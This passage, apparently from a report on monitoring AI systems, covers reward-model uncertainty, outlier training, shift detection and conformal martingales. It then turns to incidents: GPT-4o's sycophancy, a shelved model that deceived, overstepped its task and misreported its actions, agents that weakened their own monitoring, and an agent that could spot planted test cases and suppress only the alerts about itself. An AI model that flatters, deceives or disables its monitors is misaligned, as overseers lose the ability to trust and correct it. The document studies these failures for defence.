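On two benchmarks, the reward model was less accurate on the pairs it was less certain about, and its average uncertainty was higher than on its training data. Sending the uncertain pairs to the judge improved accuracy more than sending the same number of random pairs. The scheme depends on the judge being more accurate than the reward model. On a hard set of comparisons designed to mislead by style, the judge DeepSeek-R1 was right 78.9% of the time, while a leading ordinary reward model was right 46.6% of the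 time, which is below chance. If both models misjudge a pair for the same reason, the error remains whether or not the pair is sent to the judge.

The choice of uncertainty method may matter less than the model it is applied to. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared common methods for reward models and found that model size and starting weights had the largest effect on accuracy and calibration.

### Training on examples of outliers

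A more direct approach is to show the network strange inputs during training and penalise it for being confident about them. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with ordinary images and half with noise (scrambled or random images), and trained the network to assign equal probability to every class on the noise. In a stricter version, the training procedure first adjusted each noise image to make the network as confident as possible, then penalised that confidence. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a similar scheme, called outlier exposure, at about the same time, using large collections of real images as the outliers.

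The table gives the average confidence of a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The ideal confidence on any image outside its ten categories would be 10%.

| Test images | Ordinary training | With noise | With adjusted noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise adjusted to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
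| Photographs in 100 other categories | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |

Training on noise made the classifier cautious about noise and, to a useful extent, about house numbers, but no more cautious about photographs of unfamiliar things. Training on plain noise didn't even protect against adjusted noise. Accuracy on the original task hardly changed. The caution extends only to inputs that resemble the outliers used in training, as Li and colleagues later found with their class for "anything else". A guard model trained to doubt random strings of words would presumably remain just as confident about a lie in fluent English.

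The theorem still applies after this training, and Hein and colleagues could always find a factor that made the network 99.9% confident. For the classifier trained on CIFAR-100, the median factor was 9.9 both before and after training on adjusted noise.

### Predicting the tool's own errors

*DEUP* (Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction; Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) trains a second model to predict how wrong the first one will be, instead of measuring distance or disagreement. The method subtracts an estimate of the error that no model could avoid and treats the rest as epistemic uncertainty. If no such estimate is available, the total predicted error serves as an upper bound on epistemic uncertainty.

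This can reveal misspecification, which the spread among hypotheses can't. The learner that had settled on a probability of 0.8 for a coin with a true probability of 0.6 had no spread left, but its average squared error was 0.28. Chance accounts for 0.24 of that, and the wrong hypothesis accounts for the remaining 0.04, which is (0.8 − 0.6)². A second model trained on the outcomes of the tosses could learn this figure.

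In one example, Lahlou and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to a curve, using points at both ends of an interval and none in the middle. Its estimated uncertainty in the middle was much too small. After they added five points, the estimated uncertainty was almost zero everywhere. A second model, trained on the first model's errors, gave far more reasonable estimates.

DEUP needs labelled errors from the kind of input that will come later, so it suits tools that keep receiving new labels. Once the first model has been retrained on a mistake, the recorded error is out of date, so Lahlou and colleagues also give the second model features such as the density of training data around an input. They present DEUP as a way to handle modest changes, where new inputs differ slightly from most of the old ones.

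Under a larger change, the second model has the same problem as the first. If it drifts towards its best constant guess, it will predict the average past error. For a monitor that was wrong in 2% of training cases, it would predict a reassuringly low 2% chance of error on an input unlike any of them. The uncertainty probes that Stacey and colleagues tested are error predictors of this kind, and most did worse than the language model's own probability under distribution shift.

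### Making a model artificially uncertain

An error predictor also needs errors to learn from, and strong language models make few on the questions that builders have labels for. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) produce more errors by damaging a copy of the model. They either switch off random parts of its attention layers (dropout) or train it to get some of the easy questions wrong (unlearning). They then train a probe to predict from the damaged copy's activations which answers are right, and use the probe on the original model.

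They trained the probes on 1,000 easy questions and tested them on two hard sets, GPQA and the science and technology part of MMLU-Pro. With three language models and probes that read the activations either before or after the answer, this made 12 comparisons. Their main measure was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Dropout improved it in 11 of the 12 cases and unlearning in 10. Some results for probes that read the activations after the answer were:

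| Model and test | Measure | Ordinary probe | Unlearning | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPQA | Brier score | 0.494 | 0.320 | 0.227 |
| | AUROC | 0.685 | 0.532 | 0.624 |
| Gemma 3 12B, GPQA | Brier score | 0.598 | 0.330 | 0.531 |
| | AUROC | 0.486 | 0.417 | 0.529 |
| Phi-4, MMLU-Pro | Brier score | 0.265 | 0.206 | 0.206 |
| | AUROC | 0.683 | 0.719 | 0.655 |

The improvement comes almost entirely from lower confidence. The probes didn't get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Dropout lowered the AUROC in half of the cases, and unlearning raised it in only four. A probe that always output 50% would have a Brier score of 0.25, which beats the dropout probe in eight of the 12 cases. The ordinary probe was so overconfident that its score had a lot of room to improve.

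Lower confidence can still be useful. Llama answered only 24.7% of the GPQA questions correctly. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 4, answering them all earns about −2.8 per question. A probe that only detected that the set as a whole was difficult would raise this to 0 by making Llama abstain every time.

This training also causes unnecessary doubt about easy questions. On a set of school science questions, dropout made the Brier score worse in five of six cases, and for one probe the calibration error rose from 5.4% to 19.9%. Hager and colleagues report that artificial uncertainty matched or beat the ordinary probe in every case on this set, but they use the better of the two methods each time, while a builder has to choose one beforehand.

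### Language models that guess

A language model used as a judge can abstain by saying that it doesn't know or that two responses are tied. Whether it does depends partly on how its training rewarded guesses. If a right verdict scores 1 and both a wrong verdict and an abstention score 0, guessing never scores lower than abstaining. A judge that has no idea which of two responses is better averages 0.5 by picking one. If a wrong verdict instead scores −4, the same guess averages −1.5, so abstaining, which still scores 0, is better.

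Such a reward only helps if the judge can distinguish its correct verdicts from its wrong ones. Suppose it is right 70% of the time but cannot tell which verdicts are right. Each verdict then has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so training pushes the judge to abstain on everything, including the 70% it would have got right. If it can distinguish the cases well, it will still give most of its correct verdicts under the same reward.

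How well a model judges depends on how much it knows as well as how often it guesses. Suppose model A answers 80 of 100 factual questions correctly and guesses wrongly on half of the rest, while model B answers 50 correctly and guesses wrongly on a tenth of the rest. A makes ten errors and B makes five. If each correct answer earns one point, A scores 40 and B scores 30 with a penalty of 4 points per error, but A scores 0 and B scores 10 with a penalty of 8, so the right choice depends on how much harm a confident wrong verdict does.

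Judging a conversation is also a different task from recalling a fact, so a model that answers "I don't know" when asked for a date may still pick a winner between two responses it can't assess. A builder can test this by mixing in comparisons that nobody could decide from the text, such as two summaries of a document the model hasn't been given, and counting how often it picks a winner.

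## Evidence from systems in use

Most monitors, including the probes that Google DeepMind built for Gemini, judge one case at a time. An operator can also watch the whole stream of cases, where a change too small to notice in any one of them may become obvious. If a change raises a guard model's scores by 0.2 standard deviations on average, a randomly chosen new conversation scores higher than a familiar one only 56% of the time. But the average of 1,000 scores normally varies by about 0.03 standard deviations, so a rise of 0.2 stands out. Watching the stream doesn't help with rare failures, though, because if 100 conversations in a million are bad, most batches of 1,000 contain none.

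### Comparing a recent batch with a reference batch

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton studied two-sample tests, which ask whether two batches of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Reduce each image to a short list of numbers, because such tests work poorly on thousands of pixels.
2. Compare the batches on each number separately with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test finds the value at which the shares of the two batches lying below it differ most. If 30% of the reference batch and 55% of the recent batch lie below 0.4, and the gap is nowhere larger, the result is 0.25. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if nothing has changed.
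3. Correct for running several tests. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so the alarm goes off only if some p-value is below 0.5%.

In these 2019 experiments, the best short list was the ten class probabilities from an ordinary classifier, which was convenient because developers already had the classifier. The table shows the share of simulated shifts that three versions detected on two collections of small images.

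| New images in the batch | Classifier's probabilities | Raw pixels | Network trained to tell new images from old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 3% | 1% |
| 100 | 47% | 36% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 54% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 72% | 67% |

The best version detected more than half of the large shifts with 20 images, but needed 500 to do the same for medium shifts and 10,000 for small ones. When a shift affected only a tenth of the images, it took 1,000 images to detect it more than half of the time.

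This test uses only the classifier's outputs. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that inputs can change without changing the distribution of those outputs, but they think this is very unlikely unless someone arranges it. It may be more common for alignment tools. If a guard model gives lies about failed function calls the same scores as honest conversations, its output distribution stays the same when the lies begin, so the test also misses them.

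The test also reacts to harmless changes. It flagged the standard test set of handwritten digits, which is supposed to be a random sample from the same source as the training set. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set. To find out whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a network to tell new images from old, having a person label the images it scores as most likely to be new, and checking the original classifier on those. This required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images.

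Repeating the test also makes false alarms likely. An operator who runs it every week at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changes.

### Alarms for harmful changes only

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, designed a test that an operator can consult after every new case. It extends a method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that requires the right answer to each case. The new version replaces those answers with predictions:

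1. Train a second model to predict how large the tool's error will be.
2. On labelled familiar data, choose what counts as a large error and how high a predicted error must be to flag a case. The chosen thresholds catch as many large errors as possible while keeping wrong flags below a fifth of all flags.
3. In use, track the share of cases flagged so far. Subtract the share of wrong flags found in the familiar data, and raise an alarm if the remainder clearly exceeds the old share of correct flags.

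Suppose the second model flags 10% of familiar cases. Flagged cases with large errors make up 8% of all familiar cases, and wrongly flagged cases make up 2%. In use, the share of flagged cases rises to 16%. If wrong flags still make up no more than 2% of cases, at least 14% now have large errors. Subtracting statistical margins totalling 3 percentage points leaves 11%, which is above the original 8%, so the test raises an alarm.

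The margins hold simultaneously at all times, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit however often the operator checks. The proof assumes that wrong flags don't become more common. Amoukou and colleagues don't claim this always holds, but they found only small violations in their data. An influx of harmless conversations in Swahili could violate the assumption badly if the second model predicted large errors for all of them. The theorem also doesn't guarantee detection, since the second model won't flag a new kind of lie if it predicts no error for it.

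In thousands of artificial shifts on four datasets, including house prices and credit applications, the test detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the average predicted error detected 67%, with 41% of its alarms false. The comparison somewhat favors the new test because the researchers graded each version against the same version with access to the true errors. By that standard, 2,971 of the 7,273 shifts were harmful for the new test but only 1,218 for the simpler one, and false alarms tend to make up a smaller share of all alarms when more of the shifts are harmful.

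Natural changes were harder to detect. The researchers trained models on one US state's 2014 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied them to other states and years. The test detected 48% of the harmful shifts, on average 427 cases after they began, and only about 2% of its alarms were false. Any rise in error counted as harmful here, so many of the missed shifts may have been small.

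### Disagreement as a sign of deterioration

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring), which uses disagreement instead of predicted error. D3M gives a classifier a last layer that represents many plausible sets of scores. For each batch, it draws several alternative sets of predictions, measures how often each differs from the classifier's ordinary predictions, and records the highest rate. It first does this for many familiar batches to set the alarm threshold. For example, if 95% of those batches have a maximum disagreement below 16%, a new batch at 24% triggers the alarm.

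The guarantees apply to an idealised version of D3M, for yes-or-no questions without concept shift. This version searches all classifiers that do well enough on old data. If none of them disagrees with the tool more often on new data than on old data, the false positive rate is at most the chosen level plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. If the maximum disagreement is higher on new data than on old data, the alarm goes off with high probability once the batch is large enough.

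The method must fail in a third case, which lies between these two. Suppose one alternative classifier disagrees with the tool on 2% of familiar cases and 8% of new ones, while another disagrees on 10% and 5%. The first classifier's increase suggests that the tool has become unreliable, but the maximum disagreement falls from 10% to 8%. Recall is then of the same order as the false positive rate, however many cases the operator collects. This is less likely with a more accurate tool, because alternative classifiers have less room to disagree with it on familiar data.

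The proof that disagreement reflects real errors also requires disagreement to rise by at least twice the size of the shift, measured as the share of probability that moves between old and new data. Once more than half of the probability has moved, the required rise exceeds 100%, so the proof doesn't cover the most drastic changes.

Nguyen and colleagues compared D3M with other methods on data where the classifier was known to have got worse, using batches of 50 cases and a false positive rate of 10%. Detectron, an earlier method, trains new classifiers to disagree with the classifier being monitored, which requires the original training data. Black box shift detection is closely related to the method that did best in *Failing Loudly*.

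| Change | D3M | Detectron | Ensemble | Black box shift detection | Classifier that separates new from old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients at other hospitals | 69% | 82% | 64% | 46% | 98% |
| A newly collected version of CIFAR-10 | 74% | 83% | 68% | 12% | 4% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 99% | 96% | 82% | 87% | 59% |

The best method for heart patients was useless on the new photographs, so success on one kind of change was a poor guide to success on another. D3M was more consistent across kinds of change, but its results for heart patients had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs. Its alternative predictions come from networks that share every layer except the last, so they can share errors, as reward models from one pretraining run can. Nguyen and colleagues found that the alternatives mostly agreed, and added randomness to make them differ more.

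The researchers also tested D3M on a large set of internal medicine hospital records, using a classifier that predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days. The classifier, trained on records from before 2018, lost little or no accuracy in the half-years that followed, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. To create a harmful change, the researchers trained a classifier on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data. D3M detected the drop in performance, as did every other method. These tests show that D3M can avoid needless alarms over time, but they provide little evidence about whether it detects harm better than its rivals.

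Hospitals learn within two weeks whether such a prediction was right, so the researchers could tell justified alarms from false ones. The operator of a guard model learns whether the model was right only if someone checks the conversation.

### Betting that the data have changed

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) distinguishes finding unusual cases from testing whether the stream as a whole still behaves as it did. Conformal martingales do the second by accumulating evidence from case to case.

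Each new case gets a strangeness score, such as its distance from familiar data. Its p-value is the share of cases so far, including itself, that are at least as strange. If the data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1 (with ties broken at random). An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the p-values will be small. For example, the bet could multiply the gambler's wealth by 0.5/√p after each case, where p is the case's p-value. This bet is fair because the factor averages 1 when the p-values are spread evenly.

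| Case | p-value | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.625 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 5 | 7.81 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 19.5 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 5 | 97.7 |
| 7 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 244 |

None of these cases is extraordinary, because a p-value of 0.01 turns up once in every hundred familiar cases. But five small p-values in a row are very unlikely unless the stream has changed. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who makes only fair bets has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching a wealth of 100. In general, an alarm set to sound at a wealth of 1/α has at most a probability α of ever sounding falsely. This limit holds no matter how long the monitoring lasts, so *WATCH* (2025) uses it to monitor AI systems in use.

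The gambler has to bet on the p-values alone because, as *Betting on Moments* (2026) notes, a martingale that used the full data and stayed fair for every exchangeable stream would almost surely never move from its starting value.

*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) shows that conformal martingales can be slow to raise an alarm. One cause is that the gambler slowly loses money on ordinary data. In the example, the wealth is typically around 10⁻⁸⁴ after 1,000 ordinary cases, so reaching 100 would take about 157 cases as strange as the last five, compared with four at the start. Meanwhile, the new cases join the comparison pool and begin to look normal. An operator can get faster alarms by restarting the wealth every 1,000 cases, but each restart adds up to a 1% chance of a false alarm.

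A drastic change can also have no effect on the p-values. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) proves that this can happen even if the strangeness score uses complete knowledge of the old distribution. As a simpler example, suppose strangeness is how far a conversation's length is from 300 words, and familiar conversations are equally likely to be 250 or 350 words long. If long ones replace all the short ones, every conversation is still 50 words from 300, so the scores stay the same and the gambler wins nothing.

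*The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) questions whether the guarantee holds when a learner keeps adapting in use and also produces the scores that the monitor uses. The guarantee assumes that the scores are exchangeable, but the learner's own updates can make them drift even if its environment doesn't change. A reward model that a developer keeps retraining would have the same problem.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

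Warnings from people, like statistical tests, help only if someone acts on them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail a case in which encouraging signals outweighed such warnings. On April 25, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

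OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

Before the release, the company's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and didn't mention sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release process didn't test for it. The company launched the model because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

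The A/B tests were a poor check on the new reward signal because both relied on users' immediate approval, including thumbs-up ratings. People often approve of answers that agree with them, so if flattery raises the reward in training, it is also likely to raise the test result. Collecting more ratings wouldn't have exposed this error, because both measurements shared it. The expert testers provided a more independent signal, but there was no rule for how much doubt from them should stop a launch.

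The warning eventually came from outside the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that users had complained. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded from feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours.

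OpenAI then said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the warnings were qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised evaluations for sycophancy, more weight for hands-on testing, and an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback. Sycophancy evaluations help with the next flattering model, but being able to stop a launch because experienced testers are uneasy may also help with problems that have no evaluation yet.

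### The release that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026 a warning from internal testing did stop a release. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns about the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its task without checking back for instructions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model also failed to describe accurately what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026).

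In its 2025 account, OpenAI wrote that it had used its deception evaluations more to track progress than to block launches. The later decision suggests that it had become willing to stop a release over such results. But the two cases also differ because deception was a known problem with its own tests in 2026, whereas the 2025 release process had no test for sycophancy. The shelved release is therefore good evidence that a warning can lead to action, but weaker evidence that the process would notice an unforeseen fault. Because the model was not released, no one can compare the warning with how the model would have behaved in public use.

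### Checking that the alarm still works

In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring. A disabled monitor raises no alarms, so an operator who waits for alarms can't tell whether the system is safe or the monitor is off.

Engineers solve this problem by treating the loss of an expected signal as an alarm. In a closed-circuit burglar alarm, current flows through the wires all the time and the bell rings when it stops, so cutting a wire sets off the alarm. To test an AI monitor in a similar way, an operator can regularly insert a planted case, such as a recorded conversation in which an agent deletes files without permission, and start a timer on a separate machine. If no alert arrives within five minutes, that machine calls a person. The planted case should follow the same route as real ones, and the alert should reach the person who would have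 to respond, so that the test covers every hand-over.

Even a working monitor may miss some planted cases. If it catches 95% of them and the operator inserts one every hour, alerting on every miss will produce about 440 false alarms a year. Alerting only after three misses in a row will produce about one, and will still reveal a dead monitor within roughly three hours. The operator can also track the share of planted cases caught over time. A fall from 95% to 80% would show that the monitor has weakened even though it still responds.

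Planted cases have two main weaknesses. First, an agent that can recognise them may let their alerts through and suppress only the alerts about itself, so planted cases should look like real traffic and the agent must have no access to the timer. Second, they test only failures that someone has thought of. For example, a monitor can catch every planted deletion and still miss every lie about a playlist. Regular responses to planted cases therefore show that the alarm is connected, but not that it covers an unmodeled change.

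### Failures missing from the record

A silent failure is recorded only when something else reveals it. The flattery in GPT-4o was visible to millions of users, some of whom complained. When agents broke into Hugging Face, they affected another company, yet OpenAI didn't know about it until a week later, Fortune (2026) reported. If a reward model slightly overrates forged citations, there may be no complaints, and anyone harmed may not know the cause. Recorded cases therefore overrepresent failures that are conspicuous, harm outsiders or eventually set off another alarm, so they can't be used to calculate how often alignment tools fail silently. OpenAI added a similar caution to its system card for GPT-6 Astra on September 9, noting that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

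Two independent ways of finding failures allow a rough estimate of how many both missed. Suppose a monitor finds 40 failures and employees find 20, including 10 of the monitor's 40. The monitor caught half of the failures that the employees found. If it also caught half of the others, there were about 80 in total, and both missed about 30.

This estimate is too low if the monitor and the employees tend to catch the same conspicuous incidents. OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents flagged everything that employees had reported, so the formula would put the number of missed incidents at zero. Random checks of unflagged conversations could reveal incidents that both missed, but finding rare failures this way takes a great many checks.
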